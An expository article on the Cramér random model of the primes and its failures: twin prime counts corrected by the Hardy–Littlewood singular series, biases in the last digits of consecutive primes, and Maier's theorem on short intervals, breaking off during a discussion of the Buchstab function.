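# Where the Cramér random model of primes fails, and what its failures teach about heuristic estimates

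## What is the Cramér model, and why treat primes as random?

The Cramér model is a random set of whole numbers that mathematicians use as a stand-in for the prime numbers. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. Simple questions about primes are often very hard to settle, such as how many lie in a short stretch of numbers or how far apart two neighbouring primes can be. Mathematicians can answer the same questions for a random set using standard probability, then guess that the primes behave the same way.

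Such a guess is a heuristic, meaning that it supports a conclusion without proving it. The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér introduced this one in 1936, and number theorists relied on it until 1985, when Helmut Maier proved that it makes wrong predictions about primes in short intervals.

### How the primes thin out

Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of primes as a boy and concluded that their density near a large number x is 1/log x, where log is the natural logarithm, the power to which e = 2.718... must be raised to give x. He described this in an 1849 letter to the astronomer Johann Encke, which Granville quotes in *Unexpected Irregularities in the Distribution of Prime Numbers* (1995). At this density, roughly one in 14 numbers is prime near a million, and one in 46 near 10^20.

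Adding up this density from 2 to x estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. The estimate, written Li(x), is the integral of 1/log t from 2 to x. In 1896, Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which states that π(x) and Li(x) are asymptotically equal, meaning that their ratio tends to 1 as x grows. The simpler x/log x is asymptotically equal to both, but Li(x) is much closer to the true count.

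| x | Primes up to x | One number in | Li(x) too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 168 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 10^6 | 78,498 | 12.7 | 129 |
| 10^8 | 5,761,455 | 17.4 | 753 |
| 10^12 | 37,607,912,018 | 26.6 | 38,262 |
| 10^16 | 279,238,341,033,925 | 35.8 | 3,214,631 |
| 10^20 | 2,220,819,602,560,918,840 | 45.0 | 222,744,643 |

The count for a million comes from Dixit and Pathak's *Patterns In Primes Via Probability*, and the larger counts come from Granville's *Sums of Multiplicative Functions*. The errors in the last column keep growing, but asymptotic equality requires only that they shrink towards zero as a share of the total. That share falls from 0.16 per cent at a million to about one part in ten billion at 10^20.

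### A random set in place of a fixed one

Chance plays no part in whether a number is prime. For example, 97 is always prime and 99 never is. Soundararajan, in *Small Gaps Between Prime Numbers*, therefore recommends "a liberal dose of salt" with any talk of the probability that n is prime. Such talk does make sense if we pick a number at random near x, because the chance of picking a prime is about 1 in log x. The randomness then comes from how we pick the number.

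In *On the order of magnitude of the difference between consecutive prime numbers* (1936), Cramér modelled the primes as a random set. The Cramér model contains each whole number n from 3 up with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. Cramér described it using an endless row of numbered urns, each containing black and white balls in the proportion that gives a white ball with the required probability. Someone draws one ball from each urn, and the numbers of the urns that give white balls stand for the primes. The model starts at 3 because 1/log 2 is about 1.44, which is too large to be a probability. It includes 3 with probability 0.91, 100 with probability 0.22 and a million with probability 0.07.

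Two events are independent when the probability of both happening equals the product of their separate probabilities. A number chosen at random from 1 to 12 is even with probability 1/2, a multiple of 3 with probability 1/3, and both (6 or 12) with probability 1/6, which is the product. If the range is 1 to 13, independence narrowly fails, because the product is about 0.142 while the probability of both is 2/13, or about 0.154. In the Cramér model, whether one number is in the random set is independent of whether any other is, by definition, so learning that 101 is in the set does not change the probability that 102 or 103 is.

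So the model uses only the size of n and ignores which numbers divide it. A residue class is the set of whole numbers that leave the same remainder on division by a given number. For example, the numbers ending in 7 form a residue class for division by 10. Two numbers are coprime when no whole number above 1 divides both. Every prime above 5 is coprime to 10, so it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The members of the random set, however, spread evenly over all ten last digits in the long run, so half of them are even.

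To draw predictions about the primes from the random set, Cramér regarded the primes as one member of the infinite class of all sequences that the urns could produce, and looked for relations that hold in this class with probability one. Kourbatov reprints the passage in *The Distribution of Maximal Prime Gaps in Cramér's Probabilistic Model of Primes* (2014). A relation holds with probability one when the exceptions, if any, have total probability zero. For example, an endless run of coin flips could come up heads every time, but the probability of that is zero, so tails appears with probability one.

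However, each individual sequence also has probability zero, including the sequence of primes, so a theorem about almost all sequences can never settle a question about the primes. The blog post *Goldbach a curious conjecture* (2019) calls the step from the random set to the primes "interesting nonsense", which seems about right.

### The total count

The easiest thing to predict is the number of members up to x. Its expected value, meaning its average over all the ways the draws could turn out, is the sum of 1/log n over the numbers n from 3 to x. That sum is within a constant of Li(x), so the model reproduces the prime number theorem. This is because Cramér built the density of the primes into the model.

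The standard deviation measures how far the count typically falls from its expected value. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value. For a single n, the variance is (1/log n)(1 − 1/log n), which is close to 1/log n when n is large. The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the whole count is about x/log x. The standard deviation is therefore about √(x/log x), which grows slightly more slowly than √x. At x = 10^20, it is about 1.5 billion, while the expected count is more than two billion billion.

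Cramér proved a sharper result, which Kourbatov lists among the consequences of the model. With probability one, the error returns to roughly √(2x log log x / log x) infinitely often, but for any fixed percentage, it eventually stops exceeding that size by more than that percentage. The factor log log x grows so slowly (it is 3.8 at x = 10^20) that an error of about √x remains a fair summary.

The actual primes pass this test easily. At 10^20, their count differs from Li(x) by 0.22 billion. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is equivalent to the claim that this error never grows much faster than √x.

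### Counts in very short intervals

Near x, the average distance between neighbouring primes is log x, so an interval of length c log x, for fixed c, should contain c members of the random set on average. How often does it contain exactly k?

Write h for the number of whole numbers in the interval. Each belongs to the set with probability very close to 1/log x, because log n hardly changes over so short a distance. There are about h^k/k! ways to choose which k numbers belong, where k! is the product of the numbers from 1 to k. The chosen numbers are all in the set with probability (1/log x)^k. Since h = c log x, these two factors multiply to c^k/k!. The remaining numbers must all stay out, which has probability about (1 − 1/log x)^h, and this tends to e^(−c). The answer is

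e^(−c) · c^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which also describes the number of calls reaching a switchboard in a minute when callers act independently. For c = 1, 37 per cent of intervals contain no member, another 37 per cent contain one, 18 per cent contain two and 6 per cent contain three. Setting k = 0 shows that the share of gaps longer than c times the average is e^(−c), so about one gap in seven is more than twice the average length.

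Gauss had collected data on much the same question. He divided the numbers up to three million into blocks of 100 and counted how many blocks held no primes, one prime and so on. Soundararajan notes in *The Distribution of Prime Numbers* that Gauss does not seem to have drawn any general law from these tables except the prime number theorem. The Poisson law for the primes is a well-supported conjecture. Patrick Gallagher showed in 1976 that it follows from a strong form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, an older conjecture about patterns of primes that does take divisibility into account.

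### Near-exact counts in longer intervals

The prediction that Maier refuted concerns somewhat longer intervals, from x to x + (log x)^λ, where λ is now a fixed exponent. The expected number of members is the length divided by log x, which is (log x)^(λ−1). The variance is about the same, so the standard deviation is about the square root of the expected count. For λ = 3 and x = 10^20, the interval is about 97,700 long, the expected count is 2,121, and the standard deviation is 46, or about 2 per cent of that count. For any λ above 1, this percentage shrinks towards zero as x grows.

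A typical interval therefore holds almost exactly the expected number. The prediction is about every interval, though, and that asks for more. There are x starting points up to x, and with so many attempts even an accident of probability 1/x should happen about once. What one needs is a tail bound, an upper limit on the probability of a large error. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019), in *Large Prime Gaps and Probabilistic Models*, use one called Bennett's inequality. In the present case it implies that a count with expected value μ misses μ by more than a fraction ε (with ε at most 1) with probability no greater than

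2e^(−ε²μ/3)

Now put in μ = (log x)^(λ−1) and multiply by the number of starting points, which is x, or e^(log x). The expected number of bad intervals comes to at most about

2e^(log x − (ε²/3)(log x)^(λ−1))

The first term in the exponent counts the opportunities for an accident, and the second measures how unlikely each accident is. If λ is above 2, then λ − 1 is above 1, so the second term eventually outgrows the first however small ε is, and the expression falls to zero.

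The last step uses the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which says that if the probabilities of infinitely many events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. Here the nth event is that the count in the interval starting at n differs from its expected value by more than the fraction ε. For λ above 2, the probability of this event is below 1/n² once n is large enough, and the sum of 1/n² over all n is finite. So with probability one, the count is within the fraction ε of its expected value for every interval starting far enough out. Applying this to ε = 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on shows that, with probability one, the count in every interval of length (log x)^λ starting at x is asymptotically equal to (log x)^(λ−1).

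The last bad starting point may be very large. With λ = 3 and an error of 10 per cent, the bound above outweighs the number of starting points only when log x exceeds 300, or x is about 10^130, which is far beyond any table of primes.

λ has to be strictly above 2, though expositions sometimes give the threshold as λ at least 2. For a fixed number b, an interval of length b(log x)^2 contains no members of the random set with probability about e^(−b log x), which is x^(−b). Over x starting points, this gives about x^(1−b) empty intervals, a number that grows without limit for any b below 1. The random set therefore keeps producing empty intervals of length 0.99(log x)^2, where one expects nearly log x members.

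Granville gives a more precise version, in which the count in every interval of length y, for y from 10(log x)^2 up to x, differs from its expected value by at most an error of order √y. At the bottom of that range, the expected count is 10 log x and √y is about 3 log x, so the error can still be a sizeable share of the count. It becomes negligible only when y grows faster than (log x)^2.

### Why mathematicians trusted the model

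Cramér wrote that results from the model could not in general be carried over to the primes, although other methods might sometimes later prove the same results for the primes. He found that the longest gaps in the random set have length about (log x)^2, and remarked only that "we may take this as a suggestion" of some similar relation for the primes.

Later mathematicians went further, even though they knew the model was wrong about even numbers. Pintz (2007) reports in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's Probabilistic Model for Primes* that before 1985 mathematicians generally believed the model failed only in local problems, where divisibility by small primes obviously matters, and was right about long ranges and short intervals. This was reasonable, because about half the numbers in any long interval are even and about a third are multiples of 3, wherever the interval starts. The effect of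 small primes therefore seems to be the same everywhere and to drop out of the count.

The model also had good evidence behind it. Its error for the total count of primes agreed with what the Riemann hypothesis implies, and Gallagher's work supported the Poisson law. For longer intervals, the main evidence was a theorem Atle Selberg proved in 1943. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, he showed that almost all intervals contain the expected number of primes once their length grows faster than (log x)^2. "Almost all" means that the share of exceptional starting points up to x tends to zero.

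Nobody could directly test the claim about every interval. The best proofs of the period worked only for intervals longer than √x, even assuming the Riemann hypothesis. At x = 10^100, √x is 10^50, while (log x)^3 is only about 12 million. Granville adds that most researchers expected the short-interval prediction to be true whether or not they trusted probabilistic models.

Researchers still use the model. Gilbreath's conjecture is that if you write the primes in a row, write the absolute differences between neighbours in a row beneath, and repeat, every row after the first begins with 1. *Gilbreath's Conjecture* (2026) proves that the analogous statement holds with probability one when random gaps of the Cramér kind replace the true ones, but leaves the question open for the actual primes. The short-interval prediction had a similar standing before 1985. It had been proved for the random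 set, but for the primes, Selberg's theorem covered only almost all intervals, so exceptions were possible, though hardly anyone expected to find any.

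## Why does the model miscount twin primes and other patterns?

The Cramér model chooses each number independently, so n and n + 1 are both in the random set with probability about 1/(log n)^2. Summing these probabilities gives an expected total of about 333,500 such pairs below 10^8, and with probability one the random set contains infinitely many. The primes contain only one such pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

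The model predicts about 19,400 cases below 10^8 in which three consecutive integers n, n + 1 and n + 2 are all prime, but there are none. It also fails for patterns whose numbers can all be odd, such as n, n + 2 and n + 4. These three numbers leave different remainders on division by 3, so one of them is always a multiple of 3. The only such triple of primes is therefore 3, 5, 7, while the model again predicts about 19,400 below 10^8.

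Errors of this kind are easy to spot because simple divisibility rules the pattern out. The error is harder to spot for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, which keep turning up as far as anyone has looked. The model predicts the same 333,500 pairs below 10^8 as before, because its estimate doesn't depend on whether the numbers differ by 1 or 2. The true count is 440,312, which is 32 per cent more.

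### Correcting the estimate prime by prime

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published the right correction in 1923, thirteen years before Cramér's paper. They found it by a form of Fourier analysis, but Soundararajan reaches the same answer by a short probabilistic argument.

For n and n + 2 both to be prime, neither can be divisible by a smaller prime, such as 2 or 3. Two independent random integers are both odd with probability 1/4. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, so for a random n they are both odd with probability 1/2. Treating them as independent therefore underestimates the chance that both are odd by a factor of 2.

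With 3, the error goes the other way. The probability that 3 divides neither of two unrelated numbers is (2/3)^2, or 4/9. But 3 divides neither n nor n + 2 only when n leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3, so the independent estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. For any prime p above 2, n must lie outside two of the p residue classes, so the correct probability is 1 − 2/p instead of (1 − 1/p)^2. Dividing the first by the second gives the correction factor, 1 − 1/(p − 1)^2.

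| Prime p | Chance that n and n + 2 both avoid multiples of p | Independent estimate | Ratio | Product of ratios so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 | 1.367 |
| 11 | 9/11 | 100/121 | 99/100 | 1.354 |

The product over all primes is about 1.3203. The primes above 100 together change it by only about 0.2 per cent.

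Multiplying the ratios together also assumes independence, this time between different primes. For any fixed finite set of primes, this assumption is exactly true. By the Chinese remainder theorem, every combination of remainders on division by 2, 3, 5 and 7 occurs exactly once as n runs from 1 to 210 (2·3·5·7). So 48 of these numbers are coprime to 210, and for 15 of them n + 2 is also coprime to 210. Scattering the 48 numbers at random would give about 10.97 such pairs on average, and 15/10.97 is the 1.367 in the table.

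The same argument works for any pattern. Let H be a set of k different whole numbers h₁, ..., h_k, and ask how often n + h₁, ..., n + h_k are all prime. Write ν(p) for the number of residue classes that the members of H occupy on division by p. Then n must avoid ν(p) classes out of p, so the independent factor (1 − 1/p)^k gives way to 1 − ν(p)/p. The correction is the product over all primes

𝔖(H) = ∏ (1 − ν(p)/p) / (1 − 1/p)^k

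and its traditional name is the singular series, because Hardy and Littlewood first met it as an infinite sum. Once p exceeds every difference between members of H, ν(p) equals k and the factor is about 1 − k(k − 1)/(2p²), which is close enough to 1 for the product to converge. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture states that whenever 𝔖(H) is not zero, the number of n up to x for which all k numbers are prime is asymptotically equal to

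𝔖(H) · x/(log x)^k

The singular series is zero for impossible patterns. For n and n + 1, ν(2) is 2, so the factor at 2 is zero and so is the whole product. For n, n + 2, n + 4, the factor at 3 is zero. The similar pattern n, n + 2, n + 6 leaves at least one residue class free modulo every prime, and its singular series is about 2.86.

Letting the density vary with n, as the density of the primes does, works better for numerical estimates. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, estimates the number of twin pairs up to x as 1.3203236 times the integral of 1/(log t)^2 from 2 to x. The Cramér model's estimate is the same integral without the constant.

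| x | Without the correction | With the correction | True number of twin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 162 | 214 | 205 |
| 10^6 | 6,247 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 10^8 | 333,530 | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| 10^10 | 20,761,135 | 27,411,417 | 27,412,679 |

The uncorrected estimate is still 24 per cent too low for primes up to 10^10, so counting further does not make it more accurate. The corrected estimate is off by 56 pairs up to 10^8, about one part in 8,000.

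Changing the distance between the primes provides a further check. Either both n and n + 6 are multiples of 3 or neither is, so the factor at 3 becomes 3/2 instead of 3/4, while every other factor stays the same. Pairs of primes that differ by 6 should therefore be twice as common as twins, and there are about 880,000 of them below 10^8. For a difference of 30, the factor at 5 also increases, and the singular series rises to 3.52.

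### What has been proved about twin primes

The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture remains unproved for every pattern of two or more primes. As of late 2026, nobody has even proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

In *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions*, Gou, Wang and Xu (2026) derive the Hardy–Littlewood formula for pairs of primes at any fixed distance, assuming the Ratios Conjecture. This conjecture predicts averages of quotients of the Riemann zeta function and its relatives. The zeta function encodes how the primes are distributed. They credit Lee (2026) with the first derivation of the twin prime conjecture from the Ratios Conjecture.

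The same paper proves a version of the pair formula for polynomials whose coefficients come from a finite field, a number system with a finite number q of elements. Irreducible polynomials, those that do not factor, take the place of primes. For any fixed odd q above 10^200, pairs of irreducible polynomials with a given difference occur as often as a polynomial version of the singular series predicts. Sawin and Shusterman had already shown this for many values of q. The polynomial result is probably the best theoretical evidence that the correction has the right form, since the derivation above carries over to polynomials almost unchanged.

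For the whole numbers, the main obstacle is the parity problem. Sieve methods estimate how many numbers are left after removing the multiples of small primes. They have great difficulty telling numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number, such as a prime from a product of two primes. Chen Jingrun came as close as sieves seem to allow in 1973, when he proved that p + 2 is either prime or a product of two primes for infinitely many primes p.

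Lü, Wang and Wu (2026) settled a standard test case of the parity problem in *On the Hardy–Littlewood–Chowla conjecture*. They proved that, among the primes p for which no square above 1 divides p + 2, half have a p + 2 with an even number of prime factors and half have a p + 2 with an odd number. Twin primes fall in the odd half, but the theorem does not separate them from cases where p + 2 has three or five prime factors.

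Another approach keeps both numbers prime but allows them to differ by more than 2. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by at most 70 million, the first fixed bound. James Maynard reduced it to 600 the same year, and Polymath, an online collaboration, reduced it to 246 in 2014.

These proofs use the singular series. Maynard's method, which Terence Tao found independently, starts with a pattern of k numbers h₁, ..., h_k whose singular series is not zero. It then shows that at least two of n + h₁, ..., n + h_k are prime for infinitely many n, so the bound on the gap is the length of the pattern. The shortest suitable pattern with 50 members has length 246, and the shortest with 49 has length 240. The smallest possible improvement on 246 was therefore 240, and *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) proved that bound in August.

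Several better bounds followed within days, most of them from AI systems. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists 236 from Kintali, who directed several AI systems, 212 from a group using Axiom's AxiomProver, and 186 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the argument for 186, assuming two established estimates from the literature and some integrals that other software had checked. In Han Yangmei's interview *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (2026), Su Weijie, the OpenAI statistician who had prompted the model, recalled that it got from 246 to 188 fairly smoothly and that the step to 186 took the most work. He did not expect the record to last. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that GPT-6 Astra produced at the prompting of Romyar Sharifi, is dated 4 September, the day Su announced 186.

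Bounds for patterns with more primes have improved similarly. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) shows that infinitely many groups of three primes each fit within a distance of 31,140, and cites a newer preprint that lowers this to 20,370.

These methods look unlikely to reach a gap of 2. Polymath reached 6 by assuming a generalised form of the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which holds that primes are spread very evenly over residue classes on average. Going from 6 to 2 runs into the parity problem again, and Su says better numerical optimisation alone cannot be expected to overcome it.

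### Where independence between primes breaks down

The correction for twin primes used divisibility only to adjust the density 1/log x, which came from the prime number theorem. We could try to derive the density from divisibility as well. Every composite number up to x has a prime factor no larger than √x, so a number between √x and x is prime exactly when no prime up to √x divides it. A given prime p does not divide a random number with probability 1 − 1/p. If these events were independent, the probability of being prime would be the product of 1 − 1/p over all primes up to √x.

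Franz Mertens worked out the size of such products in 1874. Over the primes up to z, the product is asymptotically equal to e^(−γ)/log z. Here γ is Euler's constant, about 0.5772, and e^(−γ) is about 0.5615. Since log √x is half of log x, taking z = √x gives

2e^(−γ)/log x ≈ 1.123/log x

which is 12 per cent too high. Near 10^8 the product suggests that one number in 16.4 is prime, while the true figure is one in 18.4.

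The products over 2, 3, 5 and 7 were exact only over complete blocks of 210 numbers. When the primes run up to √x, a complete block is as long as their primorial, the product of them all. For x = 10^8, the primes run up to 10,000 and their primorial has about 4,300 digits. The numbers up to 10^8 are a tiny piece at the start of that block, and the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees nothing about so small a piece.

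The numbers up to 10^8 are also an unusual sample, because they are all small. If divisibility by different primes were independent, three different primes between 464 and 10,000 would have a positive probability of all dividing n. But their product is more than 10^8, so no n up to 10^8 is a multiple of all three. The sets of multiples of large primes therefore overlap less than independent sets would, so together they cover more numbers and leave fewer primes. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent predicts about 6.09 million survivors up to 10^8, but there are 5.76 million.

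Small primes cause no such trouble. If z grows more slowly than any fixed power of x, the product over primes up to z gives the right proportion of survivors, asymptotically. This is why the Hardy–Littlewood argument works when the direct calculation fails. Multiplying 1 − 2/p over all the odd primes up to √x, with a factor of 1/2 for the prime 2, would overstate the number of twin primes by a factor of 1.123², or by 26 per cent. The singular series divides each of these factors by (1 − 1/p)², the factor for two independent numbers, so nearly all the correction comes from the small primes, and the prime number theorem supplies the density. Granville's later version of the random model similarly removes the multiples of small primes first, then raises the probabilities of the remaining numbers to compensate.

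### The last digits of consecutive primes

Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and each ending accounts for almost exactly a quarter of them, with a very slight imbalance related to Chebyshev's bias. In *Unexpected Biases in the Distribution of Consecutive Primes* (2016), Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan tested the natural expectation that the last digit of one prime has no bearing on the last digit of the next, at least for large primes. They counted the pairs of endings of consecutive primes among the first hundred million primes. If neighbouring endings were unrelated, each of the 16 pairs would occur about 6.25 million times.

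| Last digit of the prime | Next ends in 1 | Next ends in 3 | Next ends in 7 | Next ends in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,623,042 | 7,429,438 | 7,504,612 | 5,442,345 |
| 3 | 6,010,982 | 4,442,562 | 7,043,695 | 7,502,896 |
| 7 | 6,373,981 | 6,755,195 | 4,439,355 | 7,431,870 |
| 9 | 7,991,431 | 6,372,941 | 6,012,739 | 4,622,916 |

Consecutive primes seem to share a last digit less often than expected. If all 16 pairs of last digits were equally common, each would occur about 6.25 million times among the first 100 million primes, but the four pairs that repeat a digit each fall 26 to 29 per cent short. A prime ending in 9 is followed by one ending in 1 much more often than by another ending in 9. The bias is not specific to base ten. Among the first million primes, the remainder on division by 3 changes from one prime to the next 57 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 50.

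Some of this bias comes from the order of the candidates. After a prime ending in 9, the next numbers that could be prime end in 1, 3, 7 and 9, in that order. If each number coprime to 10 were prime independently, with probability about 0.12 to match the density of primes in this range, the next prime after one ending in 9 would end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about 30, 26, 23 and 20 per cent of the time. The actual shares are 32.0, 25.5, 24.1 and 18.5 per cent. The order therefore explains much of the bias, but a repeated 9 is still rarer than independence predicts. The effect of the order also fades in proportion to 1/log x, as the gaps between primes become long compared with 10.

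Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan trace the rest to the singular series. Two primes with the same last digit differ by a multiple of 10. Over the long run, the singular series for a pair averages 2.5 at such differences, but the early values fall short. It is 1.76 at 10 and 20, 3.52 at 30, and the first ten multiples of 10 give a total of 23.2 instead of 25. More generally, the sum of the singular series over all differences up to H is about H − ½ log H, and the missing ½ log H belongs entirely to the multiples of 10. (For remainders on division by 3, it belongs entirely to the multiples of 3.)

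Gaps between neighbouring primes are typically of length log x, so the relevant H is about log x. The shortage is then about ½ log log x out of a total of log x. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan therefore conjecture that each repeated ending has a share of

(1/16) · (1 − (3/2) · log log x/log x + ...)

and that for each pair of different endings, +1/2 takes the place of −3/2. The dots include terms of order 1/log x that depend on the digits, among them the effect of which candidate comes first. The formula fits the counts well, though it rests on the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture and so remains unproved. On this account the bias does eventually disappear, but extremely slowly. At 10^20 the leading term alone still makes repeated endings 12 per cent rarer than an even split.

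### Why typical gaps still follow the Poisson law

Although the Cramér model miscounts many patterns, it could still be right about the overall distribution of gaps between primes. It predicts that the number of primes in an interval of length c log x follows a Poisson distribution, yet it gets the frequency of almost every individual gap wrong. For example, no odd gap occurs after the one between 2 and 3, but in the model an odd gap is about as likely as the even gaps next to it.

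The errors cancel on average. For pairs of primes a distance h apart, each prime p contributes a factor to the singular series. When p = 2, the factor is 2 for even h and 0 for odd h, which averages to 1. When p = 3, it is 3/2 if 3 divides h and 3/4 otherwise, which also averages to 1.

The same thing happens for patterns of any size. If the k members of a pattern are at random positions, their remainders on division by p are random and independent, so the chance that n + h₁, ..., n + h_k all avoid multiples of p is on average (1 − 1/p)^k, exactly the independent estimate. Gallagher proved that, for each fixed k, the average of the full product 𝔖(H) over all sets H of k different numbers up to h tends to 1 as h grows. The hard part is controlling the large primes, for which the numbers up to h don't cover all the residue classes.

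We can derive the Poisson law from this average by counting the ways to choose k primes from an interval of length c log x. For example, an interval with five primes contains ten pairs. To average this number over all starting points up to x, we add the pattern counts for every arrangement of k numbers in the interval and divide by x. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture predicts that each count is the independent estimate times 𝔖(H). Because 𝔖(H) averages to 1, the average number of choices tends to c^k/k!, as it does for the random set. The averages for all k together determine the distribution, which is Poisson.

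The argument needs a strong form of the conjecture, in which the formula holds uniformly for all patterns that fit in the interval, even though their length grows with x. It also keeps c fixed, so it does not cover counts in longer intervals of length (log x)^λ, with λ above 1.

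## How did Maier prove the model wrong in short intervals?

The Cramér model predicts that, for λ above 2, every interval from x to x + (log x)^λ contains asymptotically (log x)^(λ−1) primes. Helmut Maier proved in 1985, in a paper of five pages, that the primes do not behave this way. For every λ above 1, there is a positive number δ, depending only on λ, such that

π(x + (log x)^λ) − π(x) > (1 + δ)(log x)^(λ−1)

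for infinitely many whole numbers x, and

π(x + (log x)^λ) − π(x) < (1 − δ)(log x)^(λ−1)

for infinitely many others.

The theorem contradicts the model only when λ is above 2, because for smaller λ the random set also has large irregularities. For intervals of length between log x and (log x)^2, Granville and Lumley (2020) conjecture in *Primes in short intervals* that the maximum number of primes grows surprisingly slowly as the length increases.

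Brent cites Carl Pomerance's report that Maier's theorem astonished Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg, two of the twentieth century's leading researchers on prime numbers.

### A small case with 210

The number 210, which is 2·3·5·7, is enough to show the idea behind the proof. A number 210r + j is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7 exactly when j is. Of the ten numbers from 210r + 1 to 210r + 10, only the first is coprime to 210. The next ten, from 210r + 11 to 210r + 20, include four, at j = 11, 13, 17 and 19. A complete block of 210 numbers contains 48, so the average for ten numbers is about 2.29. The same counts hold for every r, so intervals with fewer coprime numbers than average, and intervals with more, recur forever.

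Every prime above 7 is coprime to 210, so the poor windows should also contain few primes. Here are all the candidates in both windows for r from 1 to 5, with the composite ones factorised.

| r | 210r + 1 | 210r + 11 | 210r + 13 | 210r + 17 | 210r + 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 13·17 | 223 | 227 | 229 |
| 2 | 421 | 431 | 433 | 19·23 | 439 |
| 3 | 631 | 641 | 643 | 647 | 11·59 |
| 4 | 29·29 | 23·37 | 853 | 857 | 859 |
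| 5 | 1051 | 1061 | 1063 | 11·97 | 1069 |

The five poor windows contain 4 primes and the five rich ones contain 15, while a density of 1/log n would give about 8 in each group. The imbalance persists for larger numbers because the primes are spread almost evenly across the 48 residue classes coprime to 210. Near 10^8, a poor window contains 0.24 primes on average and a rich one 0.95, compared with 0.54 for ten numbers chosen without regard to 210.

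This does not yet contradict the model's prediction, which concerns intervals that grow with x. The effect of 210 becomes proportionally small in a long interval, because an interval of length h contains 48h/210 numbers coprime to 210, with an error of at most 16, the number of divisors of 210. When h is 100,000, that is at most 16 out of about 22,857. To keep the effect from shrinking in longer intervals, Maier let the primorial grow along with them.

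### Counting by rows and by columns

Let P be the product of all primes up to z. For each r from R to 2R − 1, write the numbers from rP + 1 to rP + z^λ in a row, and stack the R rows into a rectangle, called a Maier matrix. Each row is a short interval. Each column contains the numbers rP + j for one fixed j, so it is an arithmetic progression with common difference P.

If j shares a factor with P, every number in its column shares that factor, so the column contains no primes. All the primes in the matrix are therefore in the columns where j is coprime to P. Let Φ be the number of these columns.

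The prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions fills them. It states that the primes divide asymptotically equally among the residue classes coprime to P. The number of these classes is φ(P), which is 48 when P is 210. Writing x for RP, there are about x/log x primes between x and 2x, so each coprime column contains about x/(φ(P) log x) of them. The whole matrix contains Φ times as many. It has x/P rows, so the average row contains about

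Φ · P / (φ(P) log x)

primes. The expected number for an interval of this length is z^λ/log x. Dividing the average by the expected number gives

(Φ/z^λ) / (φ(P)/P)

The numerator of this fraction is the share of the numbers from 1 to z^λ that are coprime to P, and the denominator is the share in a complete block of P consecutive numbers. If the ratio is 1.01, the average row has 1 per cent more primes than the model predicts, so at least one row has an excess of 1 per cent or more. Similarly, a ratio of 0.99 means that at least one row has a deficit of 1 per cent or more.

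Since log x has cancelled, the ratio depends only on how numbers coprime to P are distributed from 1 to z^λ. *Prime number heuristics* (Ekedahl, 2005) reduces the argument to two steps, first removing the multiples of primes up to log x and then applying Cramér's model to the numbers that remain. The second step is the hard one to justify, and Pintz considers it hopeless to prove that the primes in any one short interval follow the distribution of the numbers coprime to P. Maier avoided this by averaging over many rows, so he only had to count primes in long arithmetic progressions.

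### Why the first numbers in a block are an unfair sample

For 210, the error in counting the numbers coprime to it was at most 16. That bound doubles with every further prime in P. When z is 100, P has 25 prime factors, so the bound is 2^25, or about 34 million. A row of length z^3 has only a million numbers, so the bound is useless there, and the share of numbers coprime to P in the row can differ from the share in a complete block.

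Soundararajan gives an example where one can work out the difference by hand. Let P be the product of the primes between (log x)^0.9 and (log x)/100, and let the rows have length h = (log x)^θ, with θ between 2 and 2.7. By Mertens's theorem on products over primes, the share of numbers coprime to P in a complete block tends to 0.9.

To count the coprime numbers in a row, start with all h numbers, subtract the multiples of each prime in P, and add back the multiples of each product of two such primes, which the first step subtracted twice. The count can stop there, because a product of three such primes exceeds (log x)^2.7 and is therefore longer than the row. The sum of 1/p over the primes in P tends to log(10/9), or about 0.10536, so the share is about

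1 − 0.10536 + ½(0.10536)² ≈ 0.90019

This exceeds 0.9 by about 0.02 per cent. For θ between 3 and 3.6, products of three primes fit in the row but products of four do not, so one more subtraction brings the share down to about 0.899995, below 0.9. The first range therefore gives intervals with too many primes, and the second gives intervals with too few.

### The Buchstab function

With the full primorial of z, the effect is larger. Alexander Buchstab showed in 1937 that, for any fixed u above 1, the number of whole numbers up to z^u with no prime factor up to z is asymptotically equal to

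ω(u) · z^u / log z

where ω is now called the Buchstab function. When u is between 1 and 2, these numbers are 1 and the primes between z and z^u, since a product of two primes above z would exceed z². There are about z^u/(u log z) such primes, so ω(u) = 1/u.

When u is between 2 and 3, products of two primes above z also count. Adding them up over the smaller of the two primes contributes log(u − 1)/u, so that

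ω(u) = (1 + log(u − 1))/u

For larger u, Weingartner (2026), in *Explicit bounds for Buchstab's function*, defines ω by the equation (uω(u))′ = ω(u − 1), where the dash means the rate of change. Expanding the left side gives

uω′(u) = ω(u − 1) − ω(u)

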